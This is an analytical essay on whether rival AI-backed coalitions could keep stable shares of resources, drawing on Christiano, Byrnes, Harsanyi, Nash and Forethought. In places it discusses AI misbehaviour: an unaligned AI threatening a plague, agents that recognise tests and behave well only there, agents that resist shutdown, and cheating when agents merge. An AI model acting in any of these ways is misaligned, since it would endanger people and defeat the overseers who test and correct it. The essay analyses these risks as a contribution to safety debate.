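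Christiano adds that some manoeuvres have little to do with resources. In a parliament with obscure rules, a faction might discover a procedure that favours only its own cause. Its opponents can't copy this, but they may be able to set up a different parliament. The coalitions would therefore want to keep the right to leave any institution they share.

### Advantages that others can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail, and he considers unaligned AI the most important. If people can build clever AI but can't choose its goals, building one helps only those who happen to share its goals. In the extreme case where every clever AI has the goal of making paperclips, a person who loves paperclips can build one and let it loose, but nobody else can use that plan. In a later comment, Christiano added the case where researchers know how to align AI but many people still hand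 their resources to an unaligned system because they think it's a good idea at the time.

Even an aligned agent whose goal is to do whatever a certain person wants is vulnerable, because that person has to stay alive. An AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on. People couldn't make the same threat, although they might be able to attack the machinery that keeps the AI running. Christiano thinks people could, as a last resort, go into cold storage until the danger had passed, but he is almost certain this won't be necessary.

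A rival could also persuade an owner instead of killing them. If a rival convinces the pension fund's trustees that rainforests are ugly, the trustees will tell their agent to cut down the trees, and the rival won't have to fight the agent. Owners could protect themselves by talking to others only under strict controls, but many would be reluctant to live that way. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. Christiano's example is an ideology of making the universe as complex as possible, which might win converts more easily than subtler values. He considers persuasion a more important problem than the physical fragility of humans because it matters even before AI becomes powerful.

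These weaknesses matter much less between coalitions that all have human owners. Trustees in the 30% coalition are vulnerable to the same plagues and the same arguments as trustees in the 60% coalition. The exceptions would be a coalition whose ideology spreads unusually easily, or one willing to cut its citizens off from those of other coalitions.

Values can also change from one generation to the next, which Christiano calls the most obvious and important way the assumption has failed in the past. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the twenty-first century could do little to bring them about, whereas one who trusted later generations to know better only had to hope that nobody did anything rash in the meantime. But Christiano is perhaps ten times less worried about generational change than about other changes in values. Today's values came from many generations giving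 way to the next, and he is inclined to give way in turn. In 2019 he also saw a good chance that machines would be making most decisions within 60 years, which would make handing over to the next generation optional. He is more worried about generations whose wishes genetic engineering has altered.

Institutions can have aims of their own, and some aims may be easier to organise people around than others. If large groups are much better at raising a measurable figure, such as this year's profit, than at anything subtler, societies might end up pursuing such figures. Christiano considers this a real problem, but a smaller one than unaligned AI. He points out that companies now use most of their influence to pay wages and dividends, and that bureaucracies are poor at defending themselves or acquiring resources. Both points are less reassuring once AI agents have replaced the employees.

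### Ruthless, reckless and single-minded rivals

Someone who doesn't care whether the world survives can take gambles that others would never copy. Christiano isn't very worried about such gambles, since he thinks people could cause extinction far more easily on purpose than through carelessness. Few people are trying to cause it, but he thinks enough are that accidents are not the greater danger. He notes that this depends on technology and could change.

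A rival without scruples has a similar advantage. The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested in the comments that an unaligned AI might gain resources fastest by creating large numbers of suffering digital minds, or might create them just so that decent opponents couldn't copy its strategy. Christiano wasn't sure the second was possible. But he accepted that if the majority had strong scruples about how to acquire resources, it probably couldn't copy every rival's strategy, unless it could agree to crush anyone who lacked those scruples.

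A coalition that wants only to expand can have an advantage even if it isn't cruel and takes no unusual risks. Suppose two coalitions each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second one of equal size, which they will divide in proportion to what each spends on the race. If both value all territory equally, each does best to spend half of its holdings, and they split the new galaxy evenly. Now suppose one cares only about new territory and spends everything. The other does best to spend about 41% of its holdings, and it gets about 29% of the new galaxy. Its share of all remaining territory falls from 50% to about 45%. It could win half of the new galaxy by copying its rival, but it would then have nothing left in the old one and would be worse off by its own standards.

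This example assumes that spending more always gains more territory. If a small fraction of a galaxy's resources were enough to launch all the probes anyone could use at close to the speed of light, whoever spent more would gain very little. The advantage is otherwise much like the one patient savers have over people who consume their income, and a majority could try to limit both advantages by taxing or restraining the minority.

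Small coalitions can also leave shared problems for large ones to solve, as Lukas Finnveden observed in another comment. Suppose an accident in a shared orbit would destroy 1% of everyone's resources, and preventing it takes 0.5% of the total. The 60% coalition stands to lose 0.6% of the total, so it gains by preventing the accident alone. The 10% coalition would lose only 0.1% and has no reason to act alone. The large coalition can't copy this, because if it waits for somebody else to act, nobody will. Finnveden's broader point is that Taylor's theorem assumes a fixed prize, but real rivals can shrink it. A minority might even threaten to destroy everything unless it got an equal share, and a majority that valued the world couldn't credibly do the same.

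### Groups that know exactly what they want

Some groups may coordinate better because they can write down their aims precisely. Two AIs with simple mathematical goals could agree on a weighted mixture of the two and build a joint successor to pursue it, which would leave them nothing to argue about. People who want to keep their options open have to decide instead who will control the proceeds of a joint venture, and under what rules. If unaligned AIs with 1% of all resources formed one very efficient coalition, humans might fail to form 99 others that worked as well.

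Christiano thinks this probably won't be a big problem. The damage can't exceed what a large coalition gains from working together, and he thinks people have reasonable ways to share control. For example, ten owners with equal stakes could hold a lottery in which the winner takes charge of everything. Each would have a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten times as much, so nobody would lose on average and they wouldn't need a joint government. They could also bargain before the draw over what the winner may do. Alternatively, they could divide the proceeds or let members vote to overrule certain uses.

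A lottery might appeal to owners for whom ten times the resources are worth ten times as much. The pension fund's trustees could hardly accept a 90% chance of losing everything, because the fund has promised to keep its members safe. The other methods require some trust, and Christiano says they work much better among people with fairly similar preferences. The loosely assembled 10% coalition would probably find them harder to use than a coalition built around a single state would.

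### Agents that defer to their owners

Wei Dai also raised a more general objection, which applies even if everyone has an aligned agent. An agent that defers to its owners will carry out their mistakes. The pension fund's trustees may have their agent buy ports because they are convinced that ports are the best long-term investment, while a rival AI that defers to nobody buys launch sites because it has worked out that they will matter more. If the rival's plan is too complicated for the trustees to understand, they can't tell their agent to copy it.

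Christiano replied that he had in mind an agent told to do something like acquire flexible influence that its owner can use later, rather than one that follows instructions such as "start a car company". Such an agent would buy the launch sites. It could look for good plans by whatever method the rival had used, so it wouldn't have to watch the rival and imitate it.

Dai answered that Christiano's earlier work described agents with much narrower tasks, such as arranging an appointment without inconveniencing anybody. He suspected that Christiano used "short-term preferences" narrowly when arguing that these agents would be safe and broadly when arguing that they could compete. Christiano explained that the narrow agents were only a step in training. The finished agent would learn from an even smarter AI and follow the preferences its owner would have after thinking them through.

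Dai asked whether an agent would resist being switched off if it believed that its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running. Christiano accepted that an owner's considered preferences might favour an agent that resists correction. But he suggested that it may be safer to make agents accept correction in every case, even when the owner would, on reflection, prefer otherwise.

Christiano's reply works if owners can trust an agent whose plans they can't follow. But that nearly assumes people have solved the alignment problem, which he already considers the most likely point of failure. Owners with less trust will insist on plans they can check, so their resources may grow more slowly. If a majority started with 60% of resources and grew at 9% a year while everyone else grew at 10%, its share would fall to about 38% after a century. Coalitions with equally cautious owners would all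 be slowed by the same amount and keep their relative positions. An AI with no owner, or a coalition whose owners had stopped checking, would gain on them.

### When copying comes too late

An attack may leave no time to copy anything. Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that good AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones, partly because destruction is easier than defence. An attacker with 1% of resources might need only one pathogen and one way of spreading it, while the defenders have to guard against every pathogen everywhere. The defenders' resources might be enough for 99 such attacks, but that doesn't help if the first one kills nearly everyone.

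Byrnes gives other reasons, including people's reluctance to trust even good AGIs and the limited resources for defence. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve the problem. The measures he thinks might work are extreme: forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, relying on friendly AGIs that don't accept human correction, or building a massive defence system.

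*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* applies the worry to people whose AGIs obey them. It argues that disaster follows if vicious people order an attack first while better people hope for peace. It concludes that the first groups with AGI will probably try to stop others from getting AGI that can rapidly improve itself, even if trying is risky. If they succeeded, there might be no rival coalitions to copy anything.

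Christiano thinks a large majority can stop a minority from doing something bad, so it doesn't have to rely on copying. When 99% of the world faces an AI with 1%, this seems a much better plan than imitation, as long as somebody notices the AI in time. A coalition with 60% would find it far harder to restrain one with 30%, which would have factories and weapons of its own.

He concludes that the assumption isn't really true, but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were and worry about the failures separately. He doesn't estimate how far off it might be, and a reader could just as well conclude from his list that the assumption is mostly false when humans compete with unaligned AI. The assumption looks more plausible for rival coalitions with human owners, similar AI and similar scruples, because most of the advantages on his list would then be available to all of them or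 to none. Copying could keep their growth rates fairly close. But Taylor's theorem still guarantees nothing to the 30% and 10% coalitions, and a majority able to stop a dangerous minority could also stop a harmless one.

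## Why several coalitions, and why not one?

So far, the three coalitions have been assumed without explanation. The fourth premise is that AI delegates will form groups, but will stop joining together before everyone belongs to the same one. The two parts of this premise are hard to reconcile, because most reasons for joining a group are also reasons for merging it with another.

### What would draw agents together

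A large group of several hundred owners can pay for things that a single pension fund can't, such as its own missile defence or chip factory. Guarding things also costs less per unit as the amount guarded grows, since a square field with four times the area needs a fence only twice as long.

Shared values make a group easier to run. If two funds want to preserve the same rainforest, one delegate can manage the land for both, and neither fund loses much when the other gets its way. Funds with opposed aims would need contracts, audits and vetoes to buy the land together.

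A common developer or state helps for more practical reasons. Delegates that run on related models may find it easier to agree, as most models did in one of the bargaining experiments. Owners in one state already share its courts, police and army, and they can't easily move a power station elsewhere.

AI delegates may also be able to check one another in ways that people can't, because an owner could lend out a copy of a delegate to be tested with thousands of staged temptations to misbehave. But a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well only there. Inspectors would learn more if they could see how the developer had trained the agent, and developers are more likely to share those records with allies than with rivals. Verification might therefore strengthen existing groups long before it lets rivals trust each other.

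### Who the coalitions might be

In 2026, the obvious candidates for such coalitions are states, companies and groups with a common creed. Computing power is one rough measure of their strength. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI. Google owned roughly a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding chips smuggled past American export controls. Including Epoch's middle estimate of the smuggling would raise the Chinese figure to about 8%.

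The distribution is similar when we count chips by location instead of owner. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The Chinese chip-maker Huawei seems unlikely to close the gap soon, since Epoch expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

By this measure the American bloc is even further ahead than the 60% coalition in the example. But computing power is only one resource, and the American share of world output is far smaller. Neither country's chips are a single pool, either. The Chinese category in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* means companies based in China, not the Chinese government, and the five American companies compete with each other.

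Companies look less independent when we ask who uses the chips. In December 2025, OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, by the middle estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Together they used less than a third of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and Google has a competing AI laboratory. A coalition built around Anthropic would therefore depend on machines that a rival could switch off. Epoch AI points out that the leading developers might use a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years. However, renting more chips wouldn't make them less dependent on the owners.

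A religion, an environmental movement or a political ideology could also pool its followers' resources across borders. Its members would mostly agree on aims, but their property would be scattered over territory that other people police. Shared values might instead spread through an AI model. If a developer trained every copy of a delegate to favour the same values, those delegates could work well together even if their millions of owners had nothing else in common, though perhaps so closely that they harmed the owners' interests.

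A state-led coalition seems the most likely of the three, because a state can protect its members' property, while the other two mostly need someone else to protect theirs.

### One developer or many

Whether one coalition forms or several may depend largely on how many parties can build AGI. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes eight futures. It sorts them by whether one party or several lead the development of AGI, and by who gains power as a result.

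| Who gains power | Several parties develop AGI | One party leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| American adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The scenarios were revised after interviews with 26 people who work on AI or geopolitics. They were chosen because they would matter most if they happened, whether or not they were probable, and none is offered as a prediction.

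"Cold War 2" is the scenario closest to a world of rival coalitions. AGI stays so expensive that only large firms and states can build it, the United States and China end up with roughly equal systems, and each tries to lock other countries into using its own. In "The Wild Frontier", chips and models spread so widely that corporations, criminals and political radicals all have AGI, and states struggle to cope. In "The New '90s", the United States is the single leader, with its companies more than a year ahead. Because AI is much better at finding security holes than fixing them, the US government takes direct control instead of letting the technology spread.

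The number of coalitions depends mostly on how much AGI costs and whether technology favours attackers. A high cost keeps the number of contenders small, and an advantage for attackers gives the leader a reason to keep everyone else from getting AGI. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", attack and defence keep pace with each other, so several parties can have AGI without upsetting the military balance.

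None of the scenarios describes rivals that settle into a stable division and trade with each other. Pavel and colleagues mention a case in which the United States and its adversaries both gain power in proportion, relative to the rest of the world, but include it in the first two rows because such gains often favour one side. The scenarios are also mainly about how AGI arrives, and a world with hundreds of developers could still form three coalitions thirty years later.

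### Who would trade with whom

Trade itself might sort agents into groups. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, model agents, human or artificial, that pass a fixed amount of money among themselves. Each agent divides its spending among sellers, including itself, in proportions that never change. An agent's long-run benefit is the amount of money it holds once the flows settle, multiplied by the usefulness of what each dollar buys. Buying from someone else therefore has a hidden cost, because the dollar might never come back.

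Suppose agent A gets a benefit of *a* from each dollar it spends on its own products and *b* from each dollar it spends on agent B's. If both spend everything on each other, each ends up with half the money, and A gets *b*/2. If A buys only from itself while B keeps buying from A, A ends up with all the money and gets *a*. A therefore has reason to trade only if *b* is at least twice *a*, and B likewise must get at least twice as much from A's products as from its own. Refusing all trade is always an equilibrium, meaning neither agent can gain by changing course alone.

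With three agents, one may be excluded from trade. Suppose each agent's products are useless to itself but equally useful to the other two, and that the first buys only from the second, the second only from the third, and the third only from the first. Each gets a third of the total benefit. The first can switch all its spending to the third, which already buys from it. Those two then get half each, and the second gets nothing. But if each agent divides its spending evenly between the other two, none gains by switching.

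Cai and colleagues consider two powerful AIs and two less capable humans, and assume that every buyer gets more for a dollar from either AI than from either human. An AI does better to buy its own products than a human's, because its own are more useful and it keeps the money. Since the AIs never buy from the humans, a human who buys from an AI eventually runs out of money. In every equilibrium, each AI trades only with itself or the other AI, and each human trades only with themselves or the other human.

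If this applies to the three coalitions, the 60% and 30% coalitions might trade with each other and ignore the third. But in the model, the weaker side can't cut its prices until a dollar buys more there, which is how poor countries sell to rich ones. Each agent also sells one undifferentiated product, so the weaker side can't specialise, whereas a coalition with the only good lithium mine would find buyers however incapable its delegates were. Cai and colleagues leave different kinds of product, impatience and a growing money supply to later work.

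### When no group gains by leaving

Game theorists have a test for whether a group will stay together. For any set of members *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the amount that *S* could secure on its own. A division of the group's total is in the core if every set *S* gets at least *v*(*S*), so that no member gains by leaving, alone or with others.

Suppose first that each of the three coalitions can keep its share without spending any of it, and that merging saves them nothing. Then *v* for any group of them is the sum of their shares, and 60/30/10 is the only division in the core. The coalitions have no reason either to merge or to stay separate.

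Now suppose that each coalition alone uses a tenth of its resources to guard against the others, which leaves 54, 27 and 9. If the two largest merge, they keep 85 of their 90. The largest and smallest together keep 65 of their 70, and the two smaller ones keep 37 of their 40. If all three merge, they need no guards and keep the full 100. A 60/30/10 split is then in the core, because every coalition and every pair does better than it could outside. Many other splits are also in the core, and the smallest coalition might bargain for anything from 9 to 15.

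A joint government also uses up resources. If including everyone uses up 7 of the 100, 93 remain. The two largest could secure 85 together and the smallest 9 alone. That adds up to 94, so no division of the 93 would satisfy everybody, and the world would have two coalitions. A small change in the amount a joint government uses up can therefore change the number of coalitions.

All of this assumes that the coalitions can't rob each other. If whoever has more than half of all resources can seize the rest without losses, the 60% coalition can secure all 100, and the only division in the core gives it everything. With shares of 40/30/30, any two coalitions could rob the third, and the core is empty. If the 40% coalition and one of the others agree to take 50 each, the excluded one can offer the 40% coalition 60 and keep 40. The newly excluded coalition can then make a better offer, and so on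 without end. Several coalitions can reach a stable division only if seizure uses up a lot of resources or something binds the coalitions to their agreements.

### Replacing rivals with one agent

In early posts on the online forum LessWrong, Wei Dai discussed how two AI agents could build the kind of joint successor mentioned earlier. The two agents inspect each other's workings, agree on a compromise between their goals, and both watch every step of the new agent's construction. Then they hand over all their resources to it and shut down. Because they shut down, neither has to prove what it wants, as long as both can check the new agent.

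One side might cheat in this procedure by keeping a hidden factory, or by slipping a flaw into the new agent that the other side fails to notice. The goals of today's AI systems are also too opaque for this kind of inspection, and delegates with human owners couldn't merge without the owners' consent. But the benefit of merging is large, because a single agent doesn't have to defend against itself or bargain with itself.

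The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that bears on what the compromise should be. Suppose that each party chooses consistently among risky options, that the merged agent does too, and that it favours whatever all the parties favour. If they agree on the probabilities, the merged agent must act as if it were maximising a weighted sum of their goals:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + *w*₃*u*₃

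Here each *u* measures how well an outcome satisfies one party, and each *w* is the weight on that party's goal. Weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 seem natural.

But that fails badly if all three parties have linear values, meaning that each further unit of resources is worth as much to them as the last. A unit used for the first party's aims then adds 0.6 to the sum, compared with 0.3 for the second party's and 0.1 for the third's, so the merged agent gives every unit to the first party. Equal weights don't help much. They make the agent indifferent between all divisions, so if the first party's aims took 1% fewer resources to satisfy, that party would again get everything.

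The difficulty disappears if each additional unit of resources matters less to a party than the last. Suppose each party's satisfaction is the logarithm of its share. The value to the agent of giving a party slightly more is then that party's weight divided by its share, and the agent keeps moving resources until this ratio is the same for everyone. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the parties receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the resources.

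Parties with linear values would need to write the division into the agent as a rule, or hold a lottery like Christiano's that gives them 60%, 30% and 10% chances of getting everything. They wouldn't mind the risk, unlike the pension fund. But the lottery would leave one winner, which is hardly a world of several coalitions.

### Parties who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the parties agree on how likely events are. Andrew Critch showed in 2017 that if they disagree, the best compromise is an agent that shifts weight over time towards the parties whose beliefs predicted events better. After each observation, the agent multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to the observation.

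Suppose the 60% coalition thinks there is a 50% chance that asteroid mining will pay, and the other two think there is a 90% chance. If it pays, the weights become 60 × 0.5 = 30, 30 × 0.9 = 27 and 10 × 0.9 = 9. With logarithmic values, the division is then about 45/41/14. If it doesn't pay, the weights become 30, 3 and 1, and the division is about 88/9/3. All three like this arrangement in advance because each expects, by its own estimate, a larger share than it started with. On average, the largest expects 67%, the middle one 38% and the smallest 13%. These shares add up to more than 100% because the coalitions disagree about the odds, so at least one will get less than it expected.

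In effect, the merged agent has arranged a bet between its owners. If their values are linear in resources, the bet can be for everything they have. So a merger doesn't guarantee steady shares. Owners who care about keeping theirs would have to forbid such bets, even though every owner would prefer to make them.

### Does it matter whether they merge?

If three rivals who trade merged into one agent bound to a 60/30/10 division, an owner might hardly notice the difference. The trustees would still decide about their rainforest, and the agent would still exchange energy for chips on their behalf. Merging would also save the tenth of all resources used for guards in the earlier example.

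The difference would appear when something went wrong. If one of three separate delegates turns out to have aims of its own, the other two can resist it, whereas a flaw in a merged agent affects everyone at once. The smallest coalition also loses the 9 it could have secured by itself, because it has handed over its weapons and factories to the merged agent. The core therefore no longer protects its share, and its 10% is only as safe as the rule inside the agent, which somebody has to make impossible to change. A small coalition might reasonably give up a good deal to avoid that position.

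The choice may be less stark than this, because an AI agent need not be a single unit. An agent needs aims, means of acting, knowledge of its situation and the ability to plan, and these can come from different places. The pension fund's aims could be written in a document that its trustees revise each year. The fund would act through its power stations, learn about its situation from a network of sensors, and rent an AI system to make its plans. People already rely on others for knowledge and planning when they hire a consultant or follow a doctor's advice.

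If three coalitions all rented the same planning system, it would be hard to say whether the world had one agent or three. Counting by aims, there would be three if the planner had no aims of its own. It may be difficult to build a powerful planner that has none, and passing information between separate parts of a system takes time, so a more tightly integrated rival might be faster. But separate parts would let coalitions merge only as far as they wanted. They could share a forecasting system and a traffic controller for spacecraft while keeping their own treasuries and armed forces. They would save less than in a full merger, but each could still leave.

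## What the coalitions would trade, and how much trade would improve the outcome

Coalitions that keep their own treasuries and armed forces can still trade, but they might have little to sell each other. Countries now trade largely because some make things that others can't, or can't make as cheaply. That reason fades if every coalition has the same technology and can build any machine out of energy and matter. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that another reason might fade too. Investors often trade because they disagree about what an asset will be worth, and they would probably disagree less if they all had superintelligent advisers.

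### What would still be worth trading

Owners would still want different things. One coalition might want rocky planets that people could live on, and another might want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space. Some owners might care far more about our solar system than about distant galaxies, while others might not mind where their resources were.

Coalitions may also differ in patience. Suppose two coalitions each hold 10 units of energy for use this century and 10 for later. The impatient coalition wants to help people who are alive now, so it values a unit this century ten times as much as a later one. The patient coalition values both equally. If the impatient coalition trades its 10 later units for 5 of the patient coalition's early ones, and each counts a later unit as worth 1, the value of the impatient coalition's holdings rises from 110 to 150 and the value of the patient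 coalition's rises from 20 to 25.

Some risks will remain however good technology gets. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example that nobody may be able to tell in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a cluster of ten galaxies is taken. A coalition with linear values would value a claim to the cluster as much as five guaranteed galaxies, because each further galaxy is worth as much to it as the last. A more cautious coalition might sell it the claim for four.

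Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine this bargaining happening before anyone has settled much of space, so the coalitions would trade claims to places they hadn't reached yet. Shipping goods between galaxies might never be worthwhile.

Such trades could greatly change the coalitions' shares of resources. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) predicts that people with linear values will end up with most resources, because others will prefer guaranteed resources near Earth to a larger but uncertain amount far away. A coalition that went from 30% of resources to 2% by selling distant galaxies would be better off by its own standards. A fall in a coalition's share therefore matters less when it sells willingly than when a rival outgrows it.

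### Trade between people who disagree about right and wrong

In the three-coalition example, the smallest coalition gives up one percentage point of all resources in return for a ban on digital minds that suffer. This is a moral trade, which Ord (2015) defines in *Moral Trade* as trade "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views".

In Ord's everyday example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce animal suffering. Her friend Paul doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat because it is convenient, but he gives 10% of his income to fight poverty. They agree that he will become a vegetarian if she gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul accepts a small inconvenience, and several hundred dollars a year go to people he wants to help. Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering at a modest price. Both think the deal makes the world better,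 though neither has changed their moral views.

Moral trade can even help direct opponents. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, the gifts largely cancel out. They could instead agree to give the money to a charity they both like. Two coalitions that spend heavily on spreading opposed ideologies could make a similar bargain.

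Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, and also that he wouldn't have stopped anyway. AI inspectors might let the 10% coalition verify that nobody in the 60% coalition's territory is building minds that suffer, but they can hardly establish what would have happened without the payment. In the example, the larger coalition had no particular wish to build such minds, so it might have refrained without being paid.

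Payments can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. A coalition might announce a plan to build minds that suffer for the same reason, which comes close to a threat. Ord isn't very worried, since people would stop offering to pay if they believed the offers made things worse overall.

He doubts that moral trade could ever bring gains as large as those from ordinary trade, which made cities and modern technology possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about the distant future, when huge numbers of AI delegates could look, at very little expense, for deals that nobody would notice today, and binding contracts might remove much of the need for trust.

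### Why some coalitions gain so much more than others

How much two coalitions gain from trade depends mainly on whether they want the same resources. Suppose one coalition owns 90% of everything and cares only about our solar system, while another owns 10% of everything and cares only about distant galaxies. Before trade, the large coalition has 90% of what it values and the small one has 10%. If the small coalition swaps its 10% of the solar system for the large coalition's 90% of the galaxies, each has everything it values, which is 11% more than before for the large coalition and ten times as much for the small one.

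Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a similar division. Most people might be content to turn the Milky Way into something like an ordinary utopia, while a minority might want to create as much wellbeing as possible and not care where. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take all the other galaxies within reach. Each group would get close to the best future it could imagine, even if the minority started with very little.

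Two coalitions gain nothing from trade if they have linear values and want the same matter for incompatible uses. Suppose both want as much worship as possible, but of different gods, and each thinks worship of the other's god is worthless. If they own 60% and 40% of all matter, one can get more only by taking it from the other. Each would be more likely to reach a deal with a coalition of environmentalists, even though the two religions seem to have more in common with each other.

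Linear coalitions can still gain from trade if they find a hybrid good, a single use of resources that satisfies both fairly well. For example, if one coalition cares only about bliss and the other only about wisdom, they could create beings who are both blissful and wise. Suppose each coalition values these beings 80% as much as its own favourite use of the same matter. If each owns half of all matter and puts it to its own favourite use, each gets 50% of the value it would get by owning everything. If they devote all the matter to the hybrid, each gets 80%.

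With a 90/10 split, the large coalition would refuse to devote all matter to the hybrid, because it would get 80% instead of 90%. But the coalitions could use half of all matter for the hybrid and half for the large coalition's favourite purpose. The large coalition would still get 90% (40% from the hybrid and 50% from the rest), and the small one would get 40% instead of 10%. If they devoted slightly less than half to the hybrid, both would gain.

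There may not be many hybrids good enough to beat splitting the resources. If two equal coalitions have linear values, a hybrid worth only 40% of the ideal to each is worse than an even split, which gives each 50%. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are probably so much better than the rest that most experiences produce less than half as much value from the same resources. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what two equal coalitions get from a split. Forethought notes that a hundredfold gain would require a single use of resources that was nearly ideal for a hundred sets of values.

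### Who gets the gains

Usually many different deals would leave both sides better off, and they have to settle on one. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash, in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a way to predict or recommend which. He required that the bargainers leave no possible gain unused, and that they do equally well if their positions are identical. The answer also mustn't depend on the units in which we measure satisfaction, or on the presence of options they wouldn't have chosen. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It selects the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

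(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

Each *u* is how well the deal satisfies one side, and each *d* is how satisfied that side would be without a deal. In the 90/10 hybrid example, the product is largest when about 31% of all matter goes to the hybrid. The large coalition's satisfaction then rises from 90% to about 94%, and the small one's from 10% to 25%.

How much each coalition ends up with depends heavily on what it would have without a deal. Suppose two coalitions would have 60 and 30 units without a deal, and could divide 100 if they cooperated. If both have linear values, Nash's rule splits the extra 10 equally, so they end up with 65 and 35.

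Now suppose that without a deal, the larger coalition would stop selling chips to the smaller one. Its own fallback would fall from 60 to 58, and the smaller coalition's from 30 to 20. The extra to divide is now 22, and the two end up with 69 and 31. The larger coalition gains 4 units without stopping the sales, because its partner has more to lose. For the same reason, the smallest coalition might benefit from keeping its own chip factories, even if buying chips would be cheaper.

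A coalition whose wants are easily satisfied may also get less. Suppose two coalitions must divide 100 units, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. One values every unit equally, while the other's satisfaction grows only with the square root of what it gets. Nash's rule gives the first about 67 units and the second about 33. People don't reliably bargain like this in experiments, and AI delegates may not either, but the result is worrying for owners such as a pension fund whose main aim is to keep its members safe.

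### Things that everyone wants a little

The gains described so far come from satisfying different aims together. Forethought's 2026 essay is about aims that people share but don't care about enough to pay for alone. It uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. Once that poverty ends, everyone who wanted it to end has what they wanted, whether or not they paid.

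Suppose a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with happy civilisations, which everybody values. Each person values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of happy civilisations. If they decide separately, they will all choose simulations. If they all agree to create happy civilisations, each gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 to them and gets a million galaxies worth 1 each, which is a thousand times better by everybody's own standards.

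These people have linear values, and people with such values usually gain little from hybrid goods. Unlike the two religious coalitions, they each also have a weaker aim that all the others share.

Forethought's second example includes ordinary needs. The world has $100 trillion and up to 10 billion decision-makers. They want basic goods such as food and shelter, but each further dollar spent on these matters less to them. Beyond that, they value a dollar spent on simulations of themselves five billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good.

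| Who decides | Basic goods | Simulations of themselves | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person who owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people, separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| 10 billion people, together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When 10 billion people act together, each dollar a person gives up puts $10 billion into the shared good, twice the $5 billion needed to outweigh the simulations. A group of fewer than five billion people would spend nothing on it.

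The result for the three coalitions depends on who makes their decisions. Suppose the million galaxy owners belong to coalitions of 600,000, 300,000 and 100,000 people. The members of the smallest coalition could make the agreement among themselves. Each would give up a galaxy worth 1,000 and get 100,000 galaxies worth 1 each, a hundredfold gain even if the other coalitions contributed nothing.

But if one ruler owned each coalition, the ruler of the smallest would give up 100,000 galaxies worth 1,000 each. In return, even full cooperation by the other two would produce only a million galaxies worth 1 each, so no such ruler would agree. For shared goods, then, the number of people with a say within each coalition may matter more than the number of coalitions. If a few hundred people took over the holdings of millions of savers, as the intelligence curse might allow, most of this gain could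 disappear.

Forethought mentions one argument that might persuade even a sole ruler to fund the shared good. Civilisations too far away for us ever to reach may exist, and some of their members may reason much as the ruler does. The ruler's decision to fund the good would then be evidence that they will fund it too, and some theories of rational choice count this as a reason to fund it. This argument, called evidential cooperation in large worlds, works only if rulers accept such a theory and believe that enough distant decisions resemble theirs.

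People who do share power face a different problem, because each would prefer that the others contribute instead. They could sign a contract that obliges them to contribute only if enough others sign. But if the contract requires everyone's signature, a single refusal voids it, and if it requires only 90%, each person can hope to be among the 10% who don't contribute.

In Forethought's model of such contracts, a contract among 1,000 people who value the shared good 1% as much as their own succeeds about a third of the time. A contract among 100 million people who value it 0.001% as much succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though success would bring each signer $900 in value for every dollar paid. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody would expect them to pay for it.

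Forethought therefore favours governments that tax people and spend the money on shared goods those people vote for. One government or a few would be enough, but millions of independent territories would struggle to make each other pay. Three broadly based coalitions could suit this proposal fairly well.

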